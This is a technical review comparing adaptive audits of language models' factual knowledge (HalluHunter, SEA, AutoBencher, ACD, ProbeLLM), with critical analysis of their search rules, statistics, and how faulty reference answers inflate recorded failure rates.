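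Either the search found facts that GPT-4o hardly ever knows, or the program that ran was more targeted than the published version. The published loop can't be exactly what ran, because it writes a question from every triplet in the chosen pool, and after a single correct answer that pool would contain nearly every unused triplet in the graph. Accuracy did fall, but the fall does not measure how well the published rules work.

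Some of the errors clustered by relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 260 of 831 questions about prime factors correctly (31%), while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 60% right. This looks like a weakness of one model, and the number of questions is large enough to rule out bad luck. GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 287 questions about binding energy and 69 of 291 about mass excess. Both are numerical properties of individual isotopes, and a physicist who understands binding energy would still look up most of the values. These errors may therefore involve numbers that few people would expect a model to remember, although the developers describe them as blind spots in nuclear and particle physics concepts.

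Accuracy also fell as questions needed more steps. On randomly chosen multiple-choice STEM questions, GPT-4o scored 72.6% with one step, 49.6% with two, 34.6% with three and 33.4% with four. Adaptive selection lowered scores further. GPT-4o's accuracy on two-step multiple-choice humanities questions fell from 74.8% to 35.6% over five rounds.

### How strongly knowledge clusters in a graph

HalluHunter's results combine the effects of weak relations, similar subjects and repeated rounds. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. "Homophily" is the tendency of linked things to resemble each other. Here it means that a model's knowledge of an entity is about as extensive as its knowledge of the entity's neighbours in the graph.

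They turned triplets from five knowledge graphs into statements and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether each was true. An entity's score K is the share of its triplets that the model accepted. All the statements were true, so a model inclined to agree would score well without knowing much. The homophily of an entity v is then

H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over its neighbours u.

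If a model accepts 80% of the triplets about France, and 70% and 90% of those about two neighbouring entities, the average difference is 0.1 and France's homophily is 0.9. Most entities had a homophily of around 0.8. But any two entities will have similar acceptance rates if the model accepts nearly all triplets or almost none, so Sahu and colleagues repeated the calculation with randomly chosen entities in place of the real neighbours. Entities were more similar to their real neighbours than to the random ones.

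Part of that difference comes from how the score is built. The triplet that links two neighbours counts towards both of their scores, whereas randomly paired entities usually share no triplet. If neither neighbour has any other triplet, their scores must match. The comparison with random entities doesn't correct for this overlap.

Their second experiment avoids the overlap because it predicts responses to new facts. They wanted to find 4,000 triplets that a model would fail to answer correctly. They asked the model about 800 random triplets, trained a predictor on the results, and used it to choose the other 3,200. One predictor used only a numerical summary of each entity's text. The other, a graph neural network, also used information from the entity's neighbours. They ran this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on all five graphs. On average, the model failed to answer correctly on 54.4% of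 the triplets chosen entirely at random, 57.4% of those chosen with the text-only predictor and 61.2% of those chosen with the graph neural network.

The last two figures include the 800 random triplets. Without them, about 63% of the facts in the neighbour-guided selection were unknown, 8 to 9 percentage points more than in a random selection. Knowing how a model does on nearby entities clearly helps to predict its errors, but a random sample would also have turned up most of the errors this method found. The larger falls in accuracy under HalluHunter are probably due in large part to its repeated rounds and its tracking of weak relations. Facts that share a relation can be much more alike than all the facts a graph holds about one entity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy, for example, fell partly because HalluHunter could return repeatedly to a single relation.

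In an earlier paper, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), Sahu, Qi and colleagues found that text was a weaker guide than links. Predictors that used an entity's text did no better overall than predictors that gave each entity an arbitrary label. The researchers concluded that similar text does not reliably mean similar knowledge. This is a reason for caution about SEA, which relies on similar text to find its next questions.

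### How SEA searches Wikipedia

Song and colleagues treat the audit as an optimisation problem with a spending limit. Let K now stand for the whole store of paragraphs, S for the paragraphs that SEA has selected, and C for the budget. For any set of paragraphs S, T(S) is the share of questions about S that the target model gets wrong. The goal is to

maximise T(S) over subsets S of K, while the cost of the questions stays below C.

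Taken literally, a single paragraph on which the model got every question wrong would achieve the objective's maximum of 1, and finding a second one would not raise the score. In practice, SEA keeps adding batches until it has used up its budget, so it collects many failures while trying to keep the average high.

Adding a batch P raises the average exactly when the model does worse on P than on the paragraphs selected so far:

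T(S ∪ P) > T(S) if and only if T(P) > T(S), provided that P is new.

SEA can't know T(P) before it asks the questions. It uses similarity to earlier errors as a substitute, and each step works as follows.

The first batch is 40 random paragraphs spread over Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions for each paragraph, and the target model answers them without seeing the paragraph. A paragraph counts as a "source error" if the target model gets more than half of the paragraph's questions wrong.

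For the next batch, SEA searches for text that resembles the source errors. A program called a sentence transformer converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and SEA treats two texts as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Comparing every source error with all 28.8 million paragraphs would be slow, so SEA first compares each error with the articles' summaries and then with the paragraphs in the closest articles. It keeps the 50 best matches for each source error and draws 40 paragraphs at random from the combined results.

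Suppose the target model misses 15 of 25 questions about one season of a small Norwegian football club. SEA would probably retrieve paragraphs about other seasons and other clubs. If the model does badly on those too, they become source errors, and the search spreads further into Norwegian football. SEA removes source errors from the store so that it doesn't retrieve them again. It keeps paragraphs that the model passed and can retrieve them again, whereas HalluHunter discards every used triplet.

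SEA also keeps a directed graph linking each source error to the later errors it led to. For each source error, it averages the model's error rate over all the paragraphs that descend from it in the graph. If the average is below 0.5, SEA stops searching near that source error. This step, called pruning, is meant to drop isolated errors. For example, a model might fail on one paragraph about a football season but do well on all similar paragraphs.

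Under the published definitions, a descendant has to be a source error, meaning the model got more than half of its questions wrong, so the average over descendants could never fall below 0.5. The working program must therefore differ slightly from these definitions, perhaps by also counting similar paragraphs that the model passed, or by dropping source errors that have no failed descendants.

Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. For every model, both the error rate in each step and the cumulative error rate tended to rise as the search went on. The same generator wrote all the questions, so the rise suggests that the choice of paragraphs made the test harder.

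### SEA against random selection

To check what caused the rise, Song and colleagues compared the full system with a version that never pruned its source errors and a version that picked paragraphs at random. With random selection, the cumulative error rate barely rose. The version without pruning fell between the random version and the full system, and Song and colleagues judged that each component contributed about equally.

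The comparison between SEA and its random version is the best evidence in either paper that feedback makes an audit find more errors. Both versions used the same store, had GPT-4o write the same kind of questions, and tested the same target model, but only the full version used earlier errors to choose paragraphs. HalluHunter's fall in accuracy was measured between early and later rounds, so anything else that changes during a run could contribute to it. That explanation is much less likely for SEA's result because its two versions ran for the same number of steps.

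The experiment doesn't show what the similar paragraphs have in common, but it may be obscurity. Sahu and colleagues found in their earlier paper that models are more accurate about entities with many links, probably because such entities appear more often in training data. A search for text similar to missed questions about a minor football club will mostly find other minor subjects. Such a search could raise the error rate just by moving away from famous subjects, even if the model had no particular weakness in football.

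A further control could separate the two explanations. An auditor would pick paragraphs from articles with few links or few readers, without using feedback, and compare the error rate with SEA's. If the error rates matched, the auditor could skip the search and ask about obscure subjects. If SEA's rate were still higher, the model's errors would have a structure that obscurity doesn't explain.

Text similarity is also a weak predictor of failures. When Song and colleagues used a paragraph's text to predict whether a model would fail on it, their accuracy was only 66–68%. This fits the modest gain that Sahu and colleagues got from text. A weak signal can still help an audit, because the next batch only needs to be somewhat harder than a random one.

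### AutoBencher

Song and colleagues also compared SEA with *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that adapts the topic of its questions. In AutoBencher, GPT-4 proposes descriptions of small test sets, such as "important events in World War II". For each description, the program retrieves relevant Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 uses them to write questions and answers. A target model then answers the questions without the articles. GPT-4 is given the earlier descriptions with the model's accuracy on each, and proposes new ones that should be harder. A run has eight rounds of five descriptions and costs about $15.

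AutoBencher's feedback is coarser than SEA's because it consists of one accuracy figure per topic. To avoid obscure subjects, AutoBencher keeps only topics whose Wikipedia article has more than 500,000 views. It then selects a topic based on how hard the questions are, how widely the models' scores vary, and how much the resulting ranking differs from rankings on older tests. The topics it found include Fordism (the system of mass production named after Henry Ford) and the Permian extinction. Gemini Pro dropped from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16 on Fordism.

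Li and colleagues tested the value of feedback by hiding the earlier accuracies from GPT-4 and simply asking it for important, difficult and varied topics. They defined difficulty as the error rate of the best model tested:

| Subject | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.440 | 0.257 |
| Economics | 0.321 | 0.206 |
| Science | 0.475 | 0.144 |

These gains are large, and the version without feedback was a reasonably strong baseline because it still chose its final topic by difficulty. Obscurity is a less likely explanation here than for SEA, since AutoBencher uses only widely read articles. GPT-4 was much better at finding hard topics when it could see how a model had done than when it had to guess, which is consistent with the doubts about how well the Prober in FACT-AUDIT judges difficulty.

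Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher, which produced 2,000 questions across Wikipedia's 13 categories. The eight models got an average of 30% of AutoBencher's questions wrong, compared with 38% of the same number of SEA questions. The claim that SEA finds 26.7% more errors comes from these averages. DeepSeek-V3 had the widest gap, with 26% wrong on AutoBencher's questions and 42% on SEA's.

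The comparison favours SEA because SEA ran a separate search for each model, while all eight models answered the same AutoBencher questions. Some of the eight-point gap therefore comes from tailoring the questions to each model, which AutoBencher can also do. If Song and colleagues kept AutoBencher's filter for popular articles, SEA also had access to harder material. The random-selection experiment has neither problem.

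SEA's cost per error was a ninth of AutoBencher's, mostly because its questions were cheaper to produce. Better searching explains only a small part of the difference. If SEA finds about 1.27 times as many errors per question, each question must cost about a seventh as much. An auditor could produce questions the same way, choose paragraphs at random, and still get most of the saving.

### The comparison with Automated Capability Discovery

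Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times more errors than Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), but ACD was not designed to find factual errors. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built it to map what a model can and can't do, including abilities that surprise its developers.

In ACD, a language model acting as a "scientist" looks at a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a computer program with instructions and a scoring rule. The scientist can make the tasks easier or harder after seeing how the target model does. A filter rejects families too similar to existing ones. The target model then attempts the tasks several times, and ACD records a success if the model consistently solves them or a failure if it consistently doesn't.

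With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new families, ranging from logic puzzles and code to creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a version of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Lu and colleagues treat both the success and the failure as discoveries. ACD's novelty filter stops it from collecting many versions of the same failure, whereas SEA is designed to collect them.

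The two counts also use different units, so a ratio between them has no clear meaning. Song and colleagues counted failed tasks for ACD and source errors for SEA, where a source error is a paragraph on which the model got more than half of the questions wrong. A failed ACD task might reflect a general inability to follow instructions in sequence, while a failed SEA paragraph might reflect only ignorance of a single football season.

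The ratio is also unstable because ACD's counts are very small. On the seven models that could run both systems, ACD recorded 13, 8, 6, 13, 5, 3 and 8 failed tasks, and SEA recorded 203, 215, 335, 294, 282, 247 and 203 failed paragraphs. The reported 40.7 is the average of the seven ratios, while dividing the totals, 1,779 by 56, gives about 32. The model with three failed tasks has a ratio of 82, and one more failed task for that model would have lowered the average to about 38.

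The claim that SEA costs 599 times less per error has the same problems, and it also reflects a difference in total spending. Song and colleagues gave both systems the same number of calls to the target model. If total spending had also been equal, SEA's cost per error would have been about 40 times lower, because it found about 40 times as many errors. A factor of 599 implies that the ACD runs cost roughly 15 times as much as the SEA runs, presumably because inventing and programming a new family of tasks takes far more work than writing questions from a paragraph.

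## Dividing questions between new topics and known weaknesses

SEA and HalluHunter find more errors by returning to areas near earlier errors, but each question used there leaves one fewer for other areas. Exploration means testing areas where the auditor knows little about the target model's performance, while exploitation means testing areas where the model has already failed.

An auditor with a limited number of questions has to divide them between new topics and known weaknesses. Suppose the auditor has 100 questions left and knows of an area where the model errs 60% of the time. Asking all 100 there should find about 60 failures. If the auditor asks 40 of them in other areas, where the model errs 10% of the time on average, the expected total drops to 40. But the auditor also learns about those areas and may find one with an even higher error rate.

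A language model left to make this choice may explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, used a fixed number of queries on abstract search tasks. In one task, it used a small fraction of its queries to explore and then switched to steady exploitation. In a tree-search task, it stayed on the branch it picked at the start. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason to divide the questions by an explicit rule, as ProbeLLM does.

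### ProbeLLM's broad and local searches

Huang and colleagues presented ProbeLLM at ICML 2026. The system asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until the model fails a set number of them. Two searches then start from these failures. The broad search, Macro, looks for new topics. The local search, Micro, asks variations on a question that the audit has already used.

Each search builds a tree. Every node is a tested question, stored with its reference answer, the model's response and the verdict, and the nodes below it are follow-up questions. ProbeLLM extends the trees by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which branch to try next. One step, or "simulation", goes like this:

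1. Choose Macro or Micro.
2. Move down that search's tree, choosing one node at each level, until reaching a question with room for another follow-up.
3. Write a new question and its reference answer.
4. Put the question to the target model and have the judge mark the response.
5. Add one visit to every node on the path, and one failure if the response was wrong.

The *Core Concepts* page of ProbeLLM's documentation illustrates Micro with a model that says London is the capital of France. Micro might follow up with "Name the capital city of France" or a multiple-choice version. Rewording the question like this mostly shows whether the first error was a fluke. Huang and colleagues also describe swapping in a different entity, which would test a new fact.

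Macro groups the earlier questions by text similarity, takes a typical question from each group, and asks a language model, the generator, for a question on a topic unlike any of them. After failures in mechanics and optics, for example, the generator might ask about quantum entanglement. The code in ProbeLLM's *MCTS Search Engine*, another documentation page, instead gives the generator five earlier failures that are as far apart as possible. In this version, the node that the system reached in step 2 doesn't directly affect the new Macro question, so choosing a path carefully matters much less for Macro than for Micro.

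The generator can use web search, a Python environment for calculations, and a program that rewords questions. For a factual question, the system usually searches the web and has a language model write a short reference answer from the results. If Python code fails, the generator receives the error message and can try again up to three times. ProbeLLM discards a question that still doesn't work and doesn't count it against the budget.

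### The selection formula

ProbeLLM uses the same formula to choose between Macro and Micro and to choose a node at each level below. Let N(v) be the number of visits to option v and E(v) the number of those visits that ended in a failure. The failure estimate is E(v)/N(v). If u is the parent, the option's score is

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

and the system takes the option with the highest score. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as an option gets more visits and grows slowly while the system visits the alternatives. The exploration weight β sets how much the bonus counts.

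Suppose the parent has 12 visits. Option A has 6 failures in 10 visits and option B has 1 in 2.

| Exploration weight | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 | B |

A has the higher failure estimate, but B's estimate rests on only two questions. With a weight of 0.5 on uncertainty, the search tests B next. With a weight below about 0.16, it would test A instead. If the model passes the next question on B, B's record becomes one failure in three questions and its score drops to about 0.80. A's score stays at about 0.85, so the search returns to A. If the model fails, B's score rises to about 1.13 and the search stays with B.

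The documented default is much higher, at 1.414 (the square root of 2), which favours exploration. If Macro questions failed 80% of the time and Micro questions 60%, the default would give Macro about 71 of 100 questions, while a weight of 0.5 would give it about 88. The code also tries any unvisited option before it applies the formula, because at a low weight an option with no visits might otherwise never get one.

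The formula rewards every failure equally, so a Macro question that reveals a new kind of error earns the same credit as the tenth variation on an old one. This is a weakness because Huang and colleagues want to find many distinct failure modes, with several examples of each. If variations on known failures fail more often than questions on new topics, the formula shifts the budget towards Micro. The bonus keeps the system from abandoning Macro, but it measures how rarely the system has tried an option, not how much new information the option is likely to give.

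The formula also treats all questions as equally expensive. With seeds from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, a Macro question used about 4,850 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and a Micro question about 3,220. The highest average costs were 8.2 cents for a Macro question and 5.5 cents for a Micro question. An auditor with a fixed sum of money might therefore choose a different split from one with a fixed number of questions.

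### Grouping failures into modes

When the search ends, ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong response differs from its reference answer. It then converts the question and this description together into a single vector. A clustering program finds dense groups of vectors and leaves the rest ungrouped. Including the error description should bring together failures with a common cause even when their subjects differ. But because the vector also reflects the question, some groups may share a subject more than a mistake.

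A language model names each group after reading a few failures from its centre and a few from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. In the invented audit of capitals, the wrong answer on Morocco and the right one on Myanmar would make a useful pair, because a description such as "gives the largest city instead of the capital" would have to account for Myanmar as an exception.

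Across five target models, the share of failures that fit no group ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups also depend on the program's settings. Huang and colleagues took pairs of failures that at least one setting had grouped together and checked how often the other settings agreed. Average agreement was between 55% and 82%, depending on the target model. At the lower end, almost half of the settings separated a typical pair, though the researchers call the groups largely stable.

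### Failure rates for twelve models

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on twelve models, with 100 simulations for each of five seed benchmarks. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the responses. Two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic subjects), are relevant to factuality. The other three test coding, language understanding and everyday reasoning.

Across the twelve models, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 86% with MMLU seeds and from 38% to 78% with TruthfulQA seeds. These are the results for seven of them:

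| Target model | MMLU seeds | TruthfulQA seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 78% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 64% |
| Granite 4.0 | 72% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 70% | 69% |
| Ministral 14B | 70% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 36% | 40% |

With 100 questions per cell, a failure rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points if the questions were independent. Follow-ups to the same seed are not, so the real margin is wider. The table is precise enough to separate DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-oss-20b from the other five models, but not to rank Granite 4.0 against Phi-4.

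These percentages are also not error rates on MMLU or TruthfulQA, because every search started from questions the target had failed and Macro was instructed to move on from topics already covered. The generator used Python more than any other tool to write questions, which suggests that many of them required calculation. The published failure modes include storing authors' names in two places in a library database design and making mistakes in 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor who wants to measure factual knowledge would have to restrict the generator to factual questions.

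In a separate run on successive OpenAI models, newer models failed less often even though the search adapted to each one. With TruthfulQA seeds, the failure rate fell from 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to 41% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). With MMLU seeds, it fell from 76% to 27%. None of these results covers the leading models of December 2026.

Failure rates depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the audit of four models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then Llama 3.3 70B as the question writer. GPT-5.2 failed 28% of the questions Claude wrote from TruthfulQA seeds and 59% of those Llama wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 28% of the questions Claude wrote from MMLU seeds and 67% of Llama's. Llama's questions produced the higher failure rate in seven of the eight comparisons on these two benchmarks.

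ProbeLLM recorded more failures with Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker of the two generators. This contradicts part of Huang and colleagues' conclusion, which is that ProbeLLM works with different generators and exposes more failures with stronger ones. Llama may have written harder questions, but it may also have written more questions that were unclear or had wrong reference answers, which would raise the recorded failure rate even if the target model made no more errors.

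### Depth and the comparison with AutoDetect

The failure rate rose with depth in the search tree on four of the five benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On the fifth, the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, it dropped slightly at the fourth level. In FACT-AUDIT, by contrast, the rate fell as the audit went on. But the same rise would occur even if each follow-up were no harder than the question before it. The formula sends the search further down branches that have produced failures, as it should, so the deepest questions come disproportionately from the model's weak areas.

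Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect, the earlier system whose question-writer ranks past cases by score. In both systems, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and Llama 3.1 8B answered them. Llama failed 78% of ProbeLLM's questions and 56% of AutoDetect's when the seeds came from TruthfulQA, and 86% and 67% when they came from MMLU.

The AutoDetect in this test was a reimplementation that differed a great deal from the original. Cheng and colleagues' original divides a task into categories and "knowledge points", writes five seed questions for each point, and then searches for low-scoring questions within that point. The reimplementation started with five questions from each benchmark, used a language model to name topics that the failures shared, and wrote three harder questions per topic. It ran for at most three rounds. ProbeLLM had web and code tools and started only from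 questions that the target had already failed.

The two systems also scored responses differently. AutoDetect's judge graded them from 1 to 5 and counted 1 and 2 as failures. Huang and colleagues reasonably describe the comparison as a point of reference. ProbeLLM as a whole recorded more failures than a simple three-round alternative, but its selection formula may have contributed little to the difference.

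One result suggests that the division between Macro and Micro hardly matters. Across models and benchmarks, Huang and colleagues found no consistent relation between the share of questions that went to each search and the failure rate. They take this as support for adaptive allocation, because no fixed ratio was best, but it is equally consistent with a formula that does no better than a coin toss. The published experiments vary the depth, tools and generator but not the selection rule. An auditor could test the rule by rerunning ProbeLLM with the same seeds, generator and tools, but choosing between Macro and Micro by coin toss and picking nodes at random. The comparison should count distinct failure modes as well as failures, because a search can raise its failure rate by finding the same kind of failure repeatedly.

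### What the theory assumes

Huang and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for the design. The argument for Micro assumes that every failed question has a neighbourhood of similar questions, each of which the model fails with probability at least p. If Micro asks n independent questions from that neighbourhood, the chance of at least one more failure is at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and ten questions, the chance of at least one more failure is about 89%. The formula is correct, but Huang and colleagues treat a single additional failure as confirmation of a failure mode. A model that failed 20% of all questions at random would produce another failure just as often. The result also assumes that errors cluster, which the audit is supposed to determine. And variations that one generator writes on one question are unlikely to be independent.

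The argument for the selection formula concerns regret, the number of failures an audit misses by not always asking in the area with the highest failure rate. Huang and colleagues argue that the average regret per question approaches zero as the number of questions grows. They rely on a standard result for choosing among several options with a formula of this type. If an option's failure rate is Δ below the best one, then in n choices the formula picks it on average at most

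8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times. For a gap of 20 percentage points and 100 questions, the limit is about 925, more than nine times the number of questions. With 100 questions the result only rules anything out if the gap is larger than about 62 points. It therefore offers little assurance about audits of the size that Huang and colleagues ran.

Trees make the problem harder because a good area may lie below a node that looks poor at first. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) proved that the worst-case regret of the formula's standard tree-search version can grow like exp(exp(D)), where D is the depth of the tree. That is about 1,600 at a depth of 2 and more than 500 million at a depth of 3. Real audits may never come near the worst case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the result and respond that Micro's extra questions make the failure estimates more stable,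 but they don't prove that this avoids the problem.

### HalluHunter's two settings

HalluHunter divides its questions using fixed probabilities instead of a bonus. It has two settings. The "explore constant" e is, despite its name, the probability of returning to weak relations, and the threshold a is the accuracy below which a relation counts as weak.

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* reports experiments that changed one setting at a time. In them, coverage is the share of entities outside the test set that the knowledge graph links directly to an entity in the set. Every run began with an accuracy of 0.605 and a coverage of 0.314.

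| Threshold a | Constant e | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 4 | Accuracy, round 5 | Coverage, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.417 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.481 | 0.424 | 0.373 | 0.471 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.522 | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.468 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.472 |

A threshold of 0.3 kept the search within fewer relations than 0.4 did. After five rounds, it gave lower coverage and almost the same accuracy, so it had found almost no extra errors. A threshold of 0.5 did no better than 0.4 on coverage and found fewer errors, probably because it included relations on which the model was right nearly half the time. On these figures, 0.4 is the best of the three.

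The case for setting e to 0.2 is weaker. In round 4, accuracy was nearly the same at 0.2 (0.424) as at 0.3 (0.429), and most of the final advantage of 0.2 came from one large drop in accuracy in round 5. In round 1, accuracy rose as the search drew more often from supposedly weak relations, although those questions should have been harder. This is possibly because the seed round asks only one or two questions about many relations, so a single chance error can mark a relation as weak. Requiring, say, ten answers before the rule can label a relation weak would reduce this problem. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether the remaining differences between settings are real.

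### When to stop

ProbeLLM stops when it reaches its simulation limit or has collected a target number of failures. HalluHunter instead recommends continuing until coverage grows more slowly or accuracy stabilises. It warns against stopping after the first two rounds, because they exploit the obvious weaknesses but reach little of the graph.

The rule would stop the paper's own default run too early. Accuracy was stable between rounds 2 and 3 (0.444 and 0.446), and the gain in coverage had dropped from 0.065 to 0.034, so both conditions favoured stopping after round 3. Two rounds later, accuracy had fallen to 0.373 and coverage had risen from 0.425 to 0.471.

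The rule needs numbers for "stabilises" and "more slowly", and it should probably require both conditions to hold for several rounds. Even then, stable accuracy can mean that the search has settled in one weak area and left others unexplored. An auditor could check by asking a final batch of questions about random facts from parts of the graph the search has not reached. If the model fails many of them in ways the audit hasn't yet recorded, the audit should continue.

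## When a recorded failure is not a factual error

A longer audit records more failures, but some of them may be correct responses that the audit marked wrong. Even when a response is wrong, the model may still encode the fact.

### Five causes of a recorded failure

An auditor can sort recorded failures by cause. These invented examples all concern the fact that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria:

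| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model answers "Lagos" however the auditor words the question |
| Known fact not applied | The model names Abuja as the capital, but also claims that Nigeria's capital is on the coast |
| Misleading question | The auditor asks which lagoon Nigeria's capital, Lagos, lies on, and the model names one without correcting the premise |
| Wrong reference answer | The model answers "Abuja", but the reference answer comes from an old source and is "Lagos" |
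| Judging mistake | The model answers "Abuja, in the Federal Capital Territory", and the judge rejects it because it differs from "Abuja" |

The model is at fault when it doesn't know a fact or fails to apply one it knows. Wrong reference answers and judging mistakes are faults of the audit. Failures caused by misleading questions are harder to assign. If a question has two right answers, the auditor is to blame, but a failure on a question with a false premise may reveal a weakness in the model.

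An auditor can tell a missing fact from an unapplied one by asking about each underlying fact separately. In the coastal example, the auditor would ask which city is Nigeria's capital and whether Abuja is on the coast. A model that answers both correctly had the facts but failed to use them, so teaching it more facts won't fix the error. Research published in July 2026 found that models often answer the underlying factual questions correctly but still get the task wrong.

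HalluHunter's two-step questions, which join two stored facts, allow a rough estimate of how much missing facts can explain. Suppose GPT-4o fails a two-step question only when it lacks one of the two facts, and that it knows each fact independently with probability k. It then knows both with probability k², and on a four-option question it guesses correctly a quarter of the rest of the time:

predicted accuracy = k² + (1 − k²) / 4.

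The one-step scores in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, corrected for guessing, give k. The predictions come close to GPT-4o's actual scores on randomly chosen questions:

| Domain | One-step accuracy | Predicted two-step accuracy | Actual two-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 82.9% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Social science | 79.2% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| STEM | 72.6% | 55.2% | 49.6% |

The average prediction is 63.0% and the average score is 62.0%, so missing facts alone could account for nearly all of the drop from one-step to two-step questions. But a model that has learned one fact in a pair is probably more likely to have learned the other. That would raise the predictions, and more of the failures would then come from models not applying facts they have learned. HalluHunter could distinguish missing facts from unapplied ones by including both one-step questions with each two-step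 question, since it already stores the triplets.

### Why a search for failures also finds faulty test cases

An adaptive search uses only verdicts, so it treats a correct response marked wrong exactly like a real error. For a good model, a faulty test case produces recorded failures more reliably than a sound one. If a model answers 96% of questions correctly, a typical sound question produces a recorded failure 4% of the time. If the same question has a wrong reference answer, it produces one about 96% of the time, because the model's correct answers are marked wrong.

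Faults can also cluster, as real errors do. If a knowledge graph lists only one of several correct values for a relation, many questions about that relation will share the fault. HalluHunter would record low accuracy on the relation and return to it. If the generator in ProbeLLM's local search repeats a mistake in the reference answer, each variation adds another recorded failure and makes that branch look more promising.

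False failures can outnumber real ones even if the faults are spread evenly. Let e be the share of cases that the model gets wrong and r the share of correct responses that the audit wrongly fails. If the audit catches every real error, the share of recorded failures that are false is

r(1 − e) / (e + r(1 − e)).

If a model errs on 4% of 1,000 cases, it makes 40 real errors and gives 960 correct responses. If 10% of the reference answers cause a correct response to be wrongly marked as a failure, the audit also records 96 of those correct responses as failures. About 71% of the 136 recorded failures are then false, and the recorded failure rate is 13.6%, more than three times the real error rate.

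The result depends heavily on how good the model is. With r still at 10%:

| Real error rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46.0% | 13% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 29% |
| 4% | 13.6% | 71% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |

An audit that was accurate enough for a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for a strong one.

Adaptive selection can make the problem worse. Suppose that in one area the reference answers are sound and the model errs 20% of the time. In another, the model errs only 4% of the time, but the audit marks 30% of its correct responses as failures. The recorded failure rates are 20% and 32.8%, so the search moves to the second area, where almost nine in ten recorded failures are correct responses. People should therefore check a sample of the failures from late in the search, because a check of the seed cases could miss the problem.

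### How people checked the reference answers

The developers of all four systems had people check some of the output, but the checks differ in what they compared:

| System | What people checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT-AUDIT | Whether the reference answer was reasonable and correct | 600 cases | 90.33% accepted |
| FACT-AUDIT | Whether the judge's grade and comment were acceptable | 600 cases | 89.02% accepted |
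| HalluHunter | Whether open answers matched the stored answer | 500 responses | The chosen matcher had 78.2% precision and 97.9% recall |
| SEA | Whether the source paragraph supported the answer | 1,000 questions | 100% passed |
| ProbeLLM | Whether the reference answer was correct | Not stated | 93.6% accepted |
| ProbeLLM | Whether the judge's verdict was right | Not stated | 100% agreement |

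For FACT-AUDIT, Lin and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers review 200 cases from each of the three subjects, sampled across the audits of all target models. The reviewers' agreement was 0.762 on reference answers and 0.658 on evaluations, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The rejection rates, about 10% and 11%, are not the same as r. A wrong reference answer can produce a false pass if the target model makes the same mistake, and reviewers could reject an evaluation for its comment even if the pass or fail was right. Still, the rates are high enough to matter for the best models. GPT-4o's recorded failure rate was 12.02%. If 10.98% of its evaluations were unacceptable and each turned a correct response into a failure, only about 1% of its cases would be real failures. This worst case is unlikely, but the published figures don't exclude it. The same assumption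 would leave Mistral-7B, which failed 54.79% of its cases, with a real failure rate of about 44%. A rejection rate for recorded failures alone, broken down by target model, would be much more informative.

The fact-checkers also rejected 13% of the evidence sets and 18% of the simulated social media threads. The target model receives this material before it answers, so these faults can cause failures too. A false passage could mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it.

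Song and colleagues report that five college students compared 1,000 randomly chosen SEA questions with the Wikipedia paragraphs behind them and found every answer present and correct. Finding no faults in a sample of that size suggests that the true rate of this kind of fault is probably below 0.3%, which is negligible compared with SEA's average error rate of 38%. Few of SEA's recorded failures can therefore come from GPT-4o misreading a paragraph.

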